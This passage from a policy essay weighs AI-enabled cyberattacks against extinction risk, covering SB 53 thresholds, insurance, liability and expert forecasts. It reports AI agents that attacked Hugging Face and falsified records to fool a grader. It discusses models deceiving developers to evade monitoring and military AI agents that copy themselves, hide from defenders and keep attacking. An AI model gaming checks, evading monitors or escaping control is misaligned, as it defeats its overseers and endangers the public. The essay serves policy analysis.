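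A California State Assembly analysis shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 also set the number of people at 100. Legislators later halved that number but did not change the $1 billion, so the two figures were probably not meant to be equivalent.

### Which cyberattacks the laws cover

SB 53's definition of a catastrophic cyberattack includes a dollar threshold, but it also requires the model to carry out the attack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal asked a model for an exploit, put it in a worm and released the worm, the attack could match NotPetya's $10 billion in damage and still fall outside this part of the definition. GovAI's worm forecast is about this kind of misuse. The definition better fits accidents like the one at OpenAI. SB 1047 would have covered more misuse, because it included models that gave "precise instructions" for attacks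 on critical infrastructure.

SB 53 counts damage to or loss of property, including intangible property. Wiped data probably qualifies, but lost sales may not, and most of the cost of a large cyberattack is lost business. In the mildest version of the Lloyd's worm scenario, cleaning up computers accounts for less than a tenth of the loss. If a court counted only the clean-up, a worm like that would have to cost more than $10 billion in total to pass the $1 billion threshold. The earlier draft referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which might have made it easier to include lost income. New York's act explicitly excludes falls in the value of shares.

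The damage must also come from a single incident, so thousands of small frauds do not count, however much they cost together. SB 1047 counted damage from a series of attacks, but only if they were on critical infrastructure.

These definitions also affect which incidents developers must report to governments. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and New York will give them 72 hours. A loss of control counts only if someone is hurt or killed. Other incidents count if a catastrophic risk causes harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

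The Hugging Face attack caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. The agents falsified records, but mainly to fool an automated grader, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. A reporting rule should clearly cover warning signs like this one.

### Thresholds at AI companies

OpenAI's 2025 safety framework tracks AI abilities that could cause more than $100 billion in economic damage, according to Halstead and Righetti. That threshold is a hundred times the figure in California's SB 53 and ten times the level that van der Merwe prefers as a trigger for safeguards against grid attacks.

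Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also covers cyber risk, but Anthropic's 2026 safety policy leaves it out. Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, so a company's formal policy is an incomplete guide to what it will do. These policies cover only especially severe risks, and companies handle lesser harms through other rules, such as terms of use.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test for "systemic risks" and reduce them. Halstead and Righetti conclude that there is little consensus on where to set the threshold for a catastrophic risk. Their forecast can't settle this, because an estimate of the damage from an AI ability does not determine how much damage is acceptable.

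Developers could use more than one threshold, which SB 53 explicitly allows. A company might start monitoring for misuse when a model could add $1 billion in damage, restrict access at $10 billion, and refuse to release the model at $100 billion. If it used only the highest threshold, it would have no planned response to a model that could enable another attack like NotPetya.

### What past attacks can teach

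One argument for a separate tier is that disasters of this kind, unlike human extinction, have happened before, so people can study them, as economists did with NotPetya.

But this evidence covers only the lower part of the range. No reliable estimate puts the cost of any past cyberattack much above $10 billion, so analysts have to use evidence from other kinds of disaster, such as pandemics, near the top of the range.

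Past attacks are also a better guide to how much damage each future attack could do than to how many there will be. Worms have been rare because elite exploits are scarce, and AI may be ending that scarcity.

### Insurance

Insurers can in principle cover losses in the intermediate range, but how well this works depends on whether the losses come separately or all at once.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a ransomware attack costing $1 million. About 100 firms will claim a total of about $100 million each year, and the total will rarely exceed $130 million. The insurer can charge each firm a little over $10,000 a year.

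Suppose instead that a worm has a 1% chance each year of hitting all 10,000 firms at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the worm hits. Insurers commonly prepare for a 1-in-200-year event, and this one is twice as likely, so the insurer needs the full $10 billion available. If keeping that much money available costs 5% a year, it adds $500 million a year, and the price per firm rises to about $60,000.

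Insurance therefore works much better for a steady stream of small attacks than for a single huge one, even when both cost the same on average. Large insurers can spread the risk further by also covering hurricanes, which are unlikely to happen in the same year as a major worm. A worm that cost $100 billion would be comparable to Hurricane Ian, but a loss of trillions would probably be too much for private insurers, and governments would have to pay much of it.

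Insurance can also prevent damage. An insurer can charge less to firms that keep offline backups or divide up their networks. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a July 2025 meeting where about fifty experts discussed such incentives. Several argued that insurance, consumer protection law and government purchasing rules had all led firms to improve their security.

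### Liability

Victims of a survivable disaster can also sue, though participants at the same meeting said it is often unclear who is responsible when an AI system fails or someone misuses it. They also pointed out that a firm pays the full cost of better security while much of the benefit goes to others. Liability would give firms a financial reason to consider that benefit.

There is some support for aiming liability at AI developers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. For most of the risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to governments and developers of general-purpose models, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable. The researchers describe this as moral hazard, because those who could prevent the harm would not bear most of it.

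The new state laws do little to make developers pay. Under New York's act, only the attorney general can bring a case, and the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can argue that someone else caused the harm. The act does leave other legal remedies in place, such as a public nuisance claim like the one California is making against OpenAI.

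Liability becomes a weaker deterrent as disasters get larger. SB 53 defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For a company just above that line, $10 billion in damages would equal about twenty years of revenue. Once damages exceed everything a company owns, a disaster ten times larger would not cost it any more. Requiring developers to carry insurance would help, but only up to the amount insurers will cover.

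Suing is even harder if the attacker used an open-weight model. The victims would have to show that the model contributed to the attack, and its developer might be in another country. The model might also be too small for these laws, which apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Guan and colleagues' experimental worm ran on a model small enough for one graphics processor. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might someday pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

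### Planning for recovery

Recovery plans are useful only if people survive to carry them out. They may be the best reason to treat catastrophes short of extinction separately, because much of the preparation is useful whatever caused the disaster. A hospital with working backups can recover from a criminal's worm, an accident at an AI company or a faulty software update.

At van der Merwe's rate, each day without power for 100 million people costs about $14 billion. Tomes guessed that the chance of a grid attack on that scale is 0.1% to 1% a year. If so, a plan that shortened the blackout by one day would be worth roughly $14 million to $140 million a year. These numbers depend on a guess, but a government could compare them with the cost of spare transformers and training.

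The United States is not yet fully prepared for a major cyberattack. CSIS points out that private companies own most critical infrastructure and, with a few exceptions, do not have to cooperate with the government in a crisis. Some centres that share threat information have lost funding and now charge membership fees, which small organisations may be unable to afford. CSIS proposes a joint operations centre where officials could coordinate in person, since an attack could disrupt the networks they would otherwise use.

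The Federation of American Scientists suggests writing crisis plans specifically for AI-enabled attacks and including AI agents in exercises. The US government's main national exercise, Cyber Storm, runs every two years. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold between one exercise and the next, so plans could go out of date quickly.

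An anonymous expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues compared AI-enabled cyberattacks to earthquakes. People in earthquake zones cannot stop the quakes, but they learn to build better and rebuild faster. The comparison works well for damaged computers and lost business, but it is less reassuring about deaths or attackers who strike again during repairs.

### Matching safeguards to the harm

Dollar estimates can also help a developer decide how much to spend on safety. Halstead and Righetti estimate that widely available AI that could write elite exploits would add $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage from worms. A safeguard that prevented half of this added damage would be worth $500 million to $5 billion a year to society. By comparison, Anthropic promised defenders up to $100 million in free use of its model through Project Glasswing.

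When developers set a threshold, they also have to decide how far ahead to count expected costs. Halstead and Righetti recommend about 6 to 12 months. That seems reasonable for a closed model if open-weight models catch up in about half a year, because the closed model's safeguards prevent much less harm after that.

The main difficulty is that the same ability can lead to harm of very different sizes. A model that writes good exploits can help someone extort one small firm, release a worldwide worm or break into a power company. The developer can't block only the $10 billion attacks, because a request for an exploit may look the same in each case. Refusing all such requests reduces several risks at once, including some that have nothing to do with money.

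A model's abilities predict some kinds of damage better than others. A developer can test whether a model can write elite exploits, which is the main obstacle to building a worm, but no single test would show that a model could cause a long blackout. It therefore makes sense to define safeguards by what a model can do and to use damage estimates to decide how strict they should be. Insurers and emergency planners can use the dollar amounts more directly.

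### What 272 experts expected

The remaining argument for a separate tier is that disasters of this kind are more likely than extinction and may happen sooner. The broadest recent evidence is a survey that Saeri and colleagues ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. The experts rated 24 types of risk over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of severity.

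| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Example of damage to infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Brief local power cut |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Power cut across a city |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities without power |
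| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Several countries without power |

Cyberattacks shared a category with the development and use of weapons, including biological and nuclear ones. On average, the experts gave this category a 21% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no additional measures against AI risks. With practical, cost-effective measures, the figure fell to 12%. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, 27% chose this category, more than any other.

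The 21% estimate covers more than cyberattacks. It is also not the chance of extinction, because the catastrophic level includes both a $100 billion loss, which society would survive, and a threat to humanity's existence. The study cannot show how the experts would have divided their 21% between these outcomes. A separate level for extinction would have made the results much more useful for this question.

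The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, where many of the worm forecasts fall. Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic level to start at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, because some risks already do more than $10 billion in damage a year, but they did not extend the level below. One of the experts asked which level to choose for a loss in between.

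### One disaster or a yearly total

Another expert wrote that attacks involving AI already far exceed "the $20b per year catastrophic economic impact level". The study has no such level, but the figure may come from spreading $100 billion over its five years. $20 billion is about 4% of the $500 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate for all cybercrime each year, so attacks that use AI in some way could plausibly have exceeded it. But criminals might have carried out many of the same attacks without AI, so AI did not necessarily cause all the damage.

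If such losses count, a catastrophe is already under way and the experts should have put the chance of one near 100%. Their average of 21% suggests that most of them were thinking of a single disaster, or only of the damage that AI adds. The scale did not specify which losses to count.

SB 53 avoids this problem by counting only single incidents, but it leaves out steady losses that could add up to more over a few years than the damage from one large worm. Emergency planners need to know how much damage could happen at once, because hospitals and repair crews can cope with only so much in a week. Police forces and insurers also need to know the total losses for each year.

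Any threshold that combines deaths and dollars implies a rough exchange rate between them. Dividing the dollar figure by the number of deaths gives very different rates for different thresholds.

| Threshold | People | Damage | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 50 killed or seriously hurt | $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE Act, original version | 100 killed or seriously hurt | $1 billion | $10 million |
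| Global catastrophe (Bostrom and Cirkovic) | 10 million killed | $10 trillion | $1 million |
| Catastrophic harm (Saeri and colleagues) | 1 million killed | $100 billion | $100,000 |

Perhaps nobody intended these figures as the value of a life, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms on their scale may not be equivalent. But the choice of thresholds affects how an event is classified. On their scale, a blackout that killed 2,000 people and cost $100 billion would be at the border of catastrophic because of the cost, but only severe if judged by deaths alone. Under SB 53, that number of deaths would be forty times the threshold.

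### Likelier than extinction, and sooner

Smaller disasters are, to some extent, more likely by definition. Every attack that costs at least $100 billion also costs at least $1 billion, so passing the lower threshold is at least as likely as passing the higher one. The more interesting question is how much more likely it is.

Saeri and colleagues cite tournament forecasts of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people by 2030. The 21% from the Delphi study is at least sixty times as high. The different thresholds could explain most of that gap, and differences in who answered could explain some of it. The experts in the Delphi study rated only risks they said they knew well, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. In earlier research, such specialists gave much higher chances of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good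 records did.

The evidence about timing is firmer at the lower end of the range, which the worms of 2017 reached before AI could help much. The evidence that a $100 billion attack will come soon is mostly how fast AI is improving.

The experts' estimate would justify some spending even if it were much too high. If the chance of a $100 billion loss over five years were only 2%, about a tenth of their estimate for weapons and cyberattacks combined, the expected loss would be $2 billion, or $400 million a year.

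## The objection that the damage would not stay bounded

The $400 million figure is based on a loss of exactly $100 billion per catastrophe. Some people think AI-enabled attacks could be far more destructive, and that the usual limits might not contain the damage.

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published a joint warning, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The text is in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The signatories expect AI-enabled attacks to become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months, and say that hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure of the internet are at risk. They describe a "limited window" for strengthening defences but set no deadline. They do not estimate losses or claim that the damage would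 be permanent, and they think AI could make software permanently more secure if defenders act now. Some signatories sell the AI and security tools they recommend.

The letter supports a forecast of more attacks, but showing that the damage would not stay bounded takes further argument. The main claims are that shared suppliers could make many organisations fail at once, that AI could break systems faster than people repair them, that military AI agents could spread out of control, and that a cyberattack could lead to war.

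### Shared suppliers

Many organisations buy the same software from the same few companies, so a fault at one supplier can stop all of them at once. Their customers then can't count on limiting their losses by switching to a rival, because the rival may have failed too.

An accident in July 2024 gave some indication of how bad this could be. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed its customers' Windows computers. The update was live for 78 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, nearly 13 times as many as NotPetya infected. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services.

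Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the outage directly cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, found that a quarter of these companies lost money. Health care companies lost $1.9 billion and banks $1.1 billion. Six airlines lost about $143 million each, while 130 manufacturers lost $36 million between them. The worldwide total must be higher, because the estimate omits smaller firms, public bodies and most companies outside the United States.

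Parametrix's chief executive, Jonatan Hatzor, said the outage showed both the possible extent of such a loss and its "boundaries". Recovery was fairly quick, and CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the Windows computers running its software were back online by 29 July. So a failure that hit millions of important computers almost at once did damage near the bottom of the intermediate range.

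But the update only crashed the computers, and an attacker could have used it to wipe them. If each wiped computer had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000, the total would have been $145 billion. At the roughly $2,700 per computer that Lloyd's assumed for its imaginary worm, the total would have been $23 billion. The higher figure is close to Halstead and Righetti's ceiling of $150 billion for a worm. That ceiling depends partly on security software detecting the worm, which would help little if the attacker controlled the security software.

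The attacker would first have to break into the supplier and get a malicious update past its checks. Russia did something similar with Ukrainian accounting software in 2017, so this is possible. The damage would still be limited to that supplier's customers.

### Banks and payments

A failure of the payments system could spread further, because almost every business depends on it. Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge (2023) modelled versions of an attack on a major payments system and estimated that it would cost the world economy between $2.2 trillion and $16 trillion over five years. The average, weighted by the probability of each version, was $3.5 trillion.

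Lloyd's itself gives some of the best reasons to doubt this scenario. *Counting the economic cost* explains that most payment companies run their own software and share few dependencies, so an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated to affect the whole system. Lloyd's also acknowledges that the cost and probability are difficult to model. It expects a full recovery by the third year, so even the $16 trillion version, equal to about ten weeks of the world's output in 2017, would be a disaster from which society recovers.

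Financial regulators became much more worried after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. American Action Forum's *The Mythos Breakthrough* describes an urgent meeting between the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the heads of the largest American banks. The governor of the Bank of England said Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber-risk world open". In June the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said that models like Mythos "can be used to destroy the financial system" (Stan, *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*, 2026).

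In August the Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks for the G20 countries, called cyber risk from the most advanced AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, told firms to prepare for disruption at many companies at once. Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, so his two warnings are not independent.

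The IMF was more measured in October. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) write in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that the harm would depend on existing weaknesses in the financial system. A payments outage would presumably do more damage if heavily indebted investors were already selling.

AI models could themselves become a shared supplier. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, consider what happens when many firms use AI agents built on the same model. The two authors work at the Federal Reserve but give only their own views. They argue that a flaw in the model is a risk that adding more agents cannot dilute. A standard formula from statistics shows why:

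variance of the share of agents that fail = *p*(1 − *p*) × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

Here *p* is each agent's chance of failing, *n* is the number of agents, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two failures. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the share that fails typically differs from 1% by about 0.3 percentage points. If the correlation is 0.1, the typical difference is about 3.2 points, and adding another million agents would barely change that.

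Nagaraj and Lee add that a popular model is an attractive target, because the attacker's gain grows with the number of users while the cost of the attack may not. Their numbers are only illustrative, so they don't measure the size of the risk. They suggest limiting how many firms depend on any one model.

### Attacks faster than repairs

People can usually reverse the effects of a cyberattack. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could make the effects last by attacking faster than people can recover. The backlog of broken systems would then keep growing, even if technicians could fix each one. Bahrami works at Dreadnode, which builds AI hacking tools, and Chang at Cisco, which sells security products.

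In the CrowdStrike outage, a faulty update crashed millions of computers in 78 minutes, and recovery took almost 11 days, about 200 times as long. The damage was not permanent because no second faulty update went out while people were making repairs. To cause lasting damage, an attack has to continue during repairs as well as be fast.

A simple model shows what a continuing attack could do. Suppose attackers disable a fraction *a* of the working computers each day, and technicians repair a fraction *r* of the broken ones. The share out of action eventually settles at:

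share out of action = *a* / (*a* + *r*)

If technicians repair 20% of the broken computers each day and attackers disable 5% of the working ones, a fifth are out of action at any time. If attackers also disable 20%, half are out of action. A hospital or bank could hardly operate like that, but the damage lasts only as long as attackers keep finding ways in. If technicians close a flaw each time they repair a computer, the share that attackers can disable each day falls. Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to keep that share high by constantly finding new flaws.

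AI can help with repairs too. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws that organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 68%. Bahrami and colleagues accept this but think attackers will benefit more for now, because an attacker needs only one way in and doesn't have to follow rules on procurement or compliance.

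Iran's petrol stations are the closest real case. Attackers disabled about 80% of the country's roughly 4,300 stations in October 2021 and about 70% in December 2023. Bahrami and colleagues attribute both attacks to Israel. Iran had 26 months to improve its defences and did not stop the second attack, but two attacks that far apart are very different from an attack every day.

Whether damage lasts also depends on how people recover:

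- **Backups.** An AI agent could quietly alter a firm's backups for weeks before attacking, so that restoring them brings back corrupted data. It could not alter copies that the firm had already taken offline. A firm with a clean copy from six weeks ago would lose six weeks of records, if it could work out when the tampering began. That would be very serious for a bank.
- **Spare equipment.** In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, researchers destroyed a 27-ton generator through a cyberattack that repeatedly connected it to the grid out of step. The largest transformers take 18 months to three years to replace. This is the best evidence for lasting damage, since restoring data can't replace a transformer. But the test used a special set-up against one machine, and a grid has some reserve capacity.
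- **Manual operation.** If staff can run pumps and switches by hand, they can keep some services going while the computers are down. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, recommend this, but say that many operators lack it because of the cost or because they trust their outer defences.

Some losses are irreversible even without physical damage. In June 2025 hackers took $90 million from the Iranian cryptocurrency exchange Nobitex and sent it to addresses from which nobody can recover it, but the loss was limited to the money they could reach.

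### Military agents that spread or survive

Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, are mainly concerned with military AI cyber agents (MAICAs), which armed forces might build to plan and carry out attacks without human direction. If the makers lost control of one, copies could survive on computers around the world and keep attacking power, water and fuel supplies. Removing every copy might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

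Their argument, from June 2025, has several steps, and the evidence for some has become stronger since then.

| Step | Evidence in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do each stage of an attack | Separate tools for six of seven stages | Largely shown, mostly in tests without defenders |
| One system can run the whole attack | "A technical possibility" | Partly shown by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face |
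| States will build such agents and aim them at infrastructure | Inferred from states' incentives | Assumed |
| The agent copies itself to new computers | Earlier research on self-replication | Shown by adaptive worms in laboratories |
| Scattered computers run one model together and replace lost parts | Research on splitting up models | Assumed for a hidden network of hacked computers |
| Defenders cannot find every copy | Past data thefts that went unnoticed | Assumed |
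| The surviving copies keep doing severe damage | No estimate of losses | Assumed |

Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that slow and unreliable connections would make it hard to run one model across scattered computers. They expect states to solve this within a few years. An agent might avoid the problem by using a smaller model that fits on one machine, but it would then be less capable.

They also answer the objection that defenders would notice large AI models moving between computers. In several breaches, including Anthem's, thieves copied hundreds of gigabytes before anyone reacted. An agent could also install full copies only on powerful computers and leave tiny programs elsewhere. However, Anthem's staff were not looking for a known threat, whereas security teams everywhere would be looking for the agent after a destructive attack. It could hide by acting only occasionally, but then it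 would do less damage.

An agent's damage may not keep growing even if the agent is impossible to remove. The makers of the Conficker worm, for example, never used it for a major attack. Surviving copies of a MAICA would be more dangerous than Conficker because they could choose new targets and methods, but operators could still protect a power station by disconnecting it or running it by hand.

Dubber and Lazar think competition will push states to use these agents before testing them fully. Bahrami and colleagues describe more careful attackers. Those who hit Iran's petrol stations in 2021 warned the emergency services and left some stations working. Before starting a fire at an Iranian steel mill in 2022, attackers checked live cameras to make sure the floor was clear. NotPetya was much less controlled, and it damaged companies in Russia itself. One careless state would be enough to start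 the scenario.

A ban would be hard to enforce, because a state that let inspectors see its exploits would lose them once others patched the flaws. Dubber and Lazar instead want governments to avoid giving such agents to allied hacking groups, and to divide critical networks into separate segments. These measures would also help against ordinary hackers.

Even if they are right, the result might stay within the intermediate range. Their definition of catastrophe puts the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the lower end.

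### From a cyberattack to a war

Patches, backups and the number of vulnerable computers limit the damage malicious software can do, but they would not limit a war that began with a cyberattack. A conventional war is endurable by Bostrom's definition, but a large nuclear war might cause a loss from which humanity never recovers, and that harm would fall outside the intermediate range.

Dubber and Lazar suggest that states might build a "cyber dead hand", an AI system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts the country off from the internet. This could appeal to countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. But an accident might look like an attack and trigger the system, for example if a faulty update cut off enough networks.

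The United States has also kept open the possibility of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government declined to promise that it would never use nuclear weapons first, or to declare that their sole purpose was to deter or answer a nuclear attack. It said this was because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do "strategic-level damage". Bahrami and colleagues treat this as relevant to cyberattacks, although the passage they quote doesn't mention cyberattacks.

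So far, cyberattacks have accompanied wars rather than started them. Hackers erased data at Iran's Bank Sepah in June 2025, four days after Israeli airstrikes began. Caracas briefly lost power when US forces entered Venezuela in January 2026, but people had already decided to send them. The fire at the Iranian steel mill caused physical damage but did not immediately lead to war. Nuclear-armed states have also said they want to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

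AI could make this record less reassuring, because it can be unclear who is behind an attack and whether anyone intended it. At first, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents were behind the July attack. If a company's agents broke into the military network of a rival nuclear power, the break-in could be dangerous even if it did little damage, because that country might have to decide how to respond before the company knew what had happened.

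### Why a median estimate misleads

Losses have a heavy tail if their probability falls only slowly as they get larger. Rare, enormous events can then account for much of the expected damage. Lloyd's payments scenario is an example. The loss in the severe case below is inferred from the other figures.

| Outcome | Chance | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such attack | 96.06% | $0 | $0 |
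| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion | $73 billion |
| Severe | 0.50% | about $9.6 trillion | $48 billion |
| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion | $19 billion |
| Total | 100% | | $140 billion |

The median outcome is no loss, but the expected loss is $140 billion. Almost half of that comes from the severe and extreme cases, which together have a 0.62% chance of occurring.

Lloyd's describes these as chances over five years, which makes the expected loss $28 billion a year. But it also calls the major case a 1-in-30-year event, which corresponds to a 3.3% chance in a single year. If the chances are annual, the expected loss is $140 billion a year.

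Expected damage also depends heavily on the largest loss that an analyst considers possible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance each year of an attack costing at least $1 billion, and that the chance of larger losses follows this formula:

chance of losing more than *x* = 10% × ($1 billion / *x*)^*α*

A smaller *α* means a heavier tail. Each time the size of the loss grows tenfold, the chance of a loss that large falls tenfold if *α* = 1, but only about 3.2-fold if *α* = 0.5. The table shows how much attacks of each size add to expected yearly damage.

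| Size of attack | *α* = 1 | *α* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $230 million | $220 million |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | $230 million | $680 million |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | $230 million | $2.2 billion |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | $230 million | $6.8 billion |

Ignoring attacks above $100 billion gives expected damage of about $460 million a year with *α* = 1 and $900 million with *α* = 0.5. Including attacks of up to $10 trillion doubles the first figure and multiplies the second by 11. Median annual damage is zero in all four cases, because nine years out of ten have no such attack.

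The low losses in Johansmeyer's record do not rule out the heavier tail. If *α* = 0.5, the chance of an attack costing more than $1 trillion is about 0.3% a year, so there would be a 92% chance of seeing none in 27 years. Facts about how attacks work, such as the number of computers that share a flaw or the time it takes to replace a transformer, are better evidence for a limit.

War has no comparable technical limit. A 0.01% annual chance of a cyberattack starting a $100 trillion war would by itself add $10 billion a year to expected damage, which equals the top of Halstead and Righetti's range for what AI would add through worms. But nobody can tell a 0.01% chance from a 0.001% chance from current evidence, and the smaller chance would add only $1 billion a year.

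## The objection that moderate disasters are used to dismiss extinction

People who worry mainly about human extinction accept that a computer worm or a blackout could do enormous damage. But they fear that governments and companies will prepare for disasters society can recover from, and treat that preparation as a reason to ignore the ones it cannot.

People in this debate often conflate three claims: that moderate disasters are likelier than extinction, that they therefore deserve more attention, and that governments can set extinction aside. The first is well supported, but it doesn't establish the other two. A homeowner is far more likely to have a burst pipe than a fire, but to decide which deserves more attention, the homeowner also has to compare the damage each would do and how much a precaution would help. The frequency of burst pipes also doesn't justify removing the smoke alarm.

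Setting extinction aside takes a separate argument that the chance is close to zero, that nobody can do anything useful about it, or that work on smaller problems already covers it. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* combines the first and third, calling extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and adding that researchers can reduce the risk by solving more tangible problems, without making extinction a global priority.

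Others distinguish catastrophe from extinction without dismissing either. The Taipei Times (2023) quotes Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, as unworried about extinction "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete". He was more worried that companies were building AI systems they could not control well, which he thought posed many risks, "maybe not literally existential". His reason for not worrying about extinction holds only while the scenarios stay vague. The attack on Hugging Face was later a concrete case of poor control, though not of anything close to extinction.

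### The argument from future lives

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. If only deaths count, they are right, because the first 99% is about 8 billion people today and the last 1% is about 80 million. Parfit believes the difference between the two wars is much greater. Survivors could rebuild, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so killing everyone also prevents all the lives people could have lived in that time.

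Bostrom put numbers on this argument in a 2013 paper. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for about 100 years, the number of future lives is:

10^9 people × 10^9 years / 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. On this view, preventing extinction deserves more effort than preventing a likely disaster that would kill a million people, even if extinction is very unlikely.

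Some philosophers reply that preventing people from existing harms nobody, so the 10^16 lives don't count. Others object to letting tiny probabilities of enormous gains outweigh everything else. Under that reasoning, you might have to give your wallet to a stranger who promises to save a trillion lives in return. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has defended a modern version.

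A cut-off can mislead when people divide a large risk into small pieces. If 100,000 people could each remove 1/100,000 of a danger, each could call their contribution negligible, and nobody would act. The chance of extinction also may not be tiny. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. A cut-off like Buffon's would not exclude a 5% risk, though it might exclude the small change that any one project makes to it.

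In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a sound probability comes either from many similar past events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their answers often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason not to rely on a figure such as 5% for extinction, but it is not evidence that the true figure is near zero. It also applies to guesses about the probability of a $100 billion blackout.

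### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a government can afford only one of two projects. The first would halve a 10% chance of a disaster that kills 1 million people this decade. The second would reduce a 0.1% chance of extinction this decade by a thousandth of its value, or one in a million. The table shows how many lives each project saves on average. The probabilities are invented, and the figure of 10^16 future lives comes from Bostrom.

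| Assumption | Project against the moderate disaster | Project against extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 8 billion people alive today count | 50,000 | 8,000 |
| Future lives count too | 50,000 | 10 billion |
| Future lives count, but the extinction project works a thousand times less well | 50,000 | 10 million |
| Future lives count, but changes in probability below 1 in 10,000 do not | 50,000 | 0 |

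The moderate disaster is a hundred times more likely than extinction in every row, but the better project differs between rows. If future lives count and there is no cut-off, the extinction project would have to be 200,000 times less effective to be the worse choice. If only people alive today count, it would have to be just over six times more effective to be the better choice, so the choice depends on rough estimates of how well each project works.

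The table also leaves out any effect a moderate disaster might have on the chance of extinction later. If the disaster raised that chance by 1 in 10,000, preventing it would also protect future lives. The first project would then reduce the chance of extinction by 5% × 1/10,000, or 1 in 200,000, which is five times the reduction from the second project. If the disaster instead frightened people into adopting better safeguards and lowered the chance of extinction by the same amount, preventing it would count as a loss under this arithmetic. Few people would accept that a government should let a million people die to bring about better safeguards, but the example shows that the comparison between the projects depends heavily on how moderate disasters affect the later risk of extinction.

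### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest case for putting other harms first. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, while people and organisations remain in control. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect better AI models to have large effects only after firms build products around them and change how people work. Their analysis excludes military AI.

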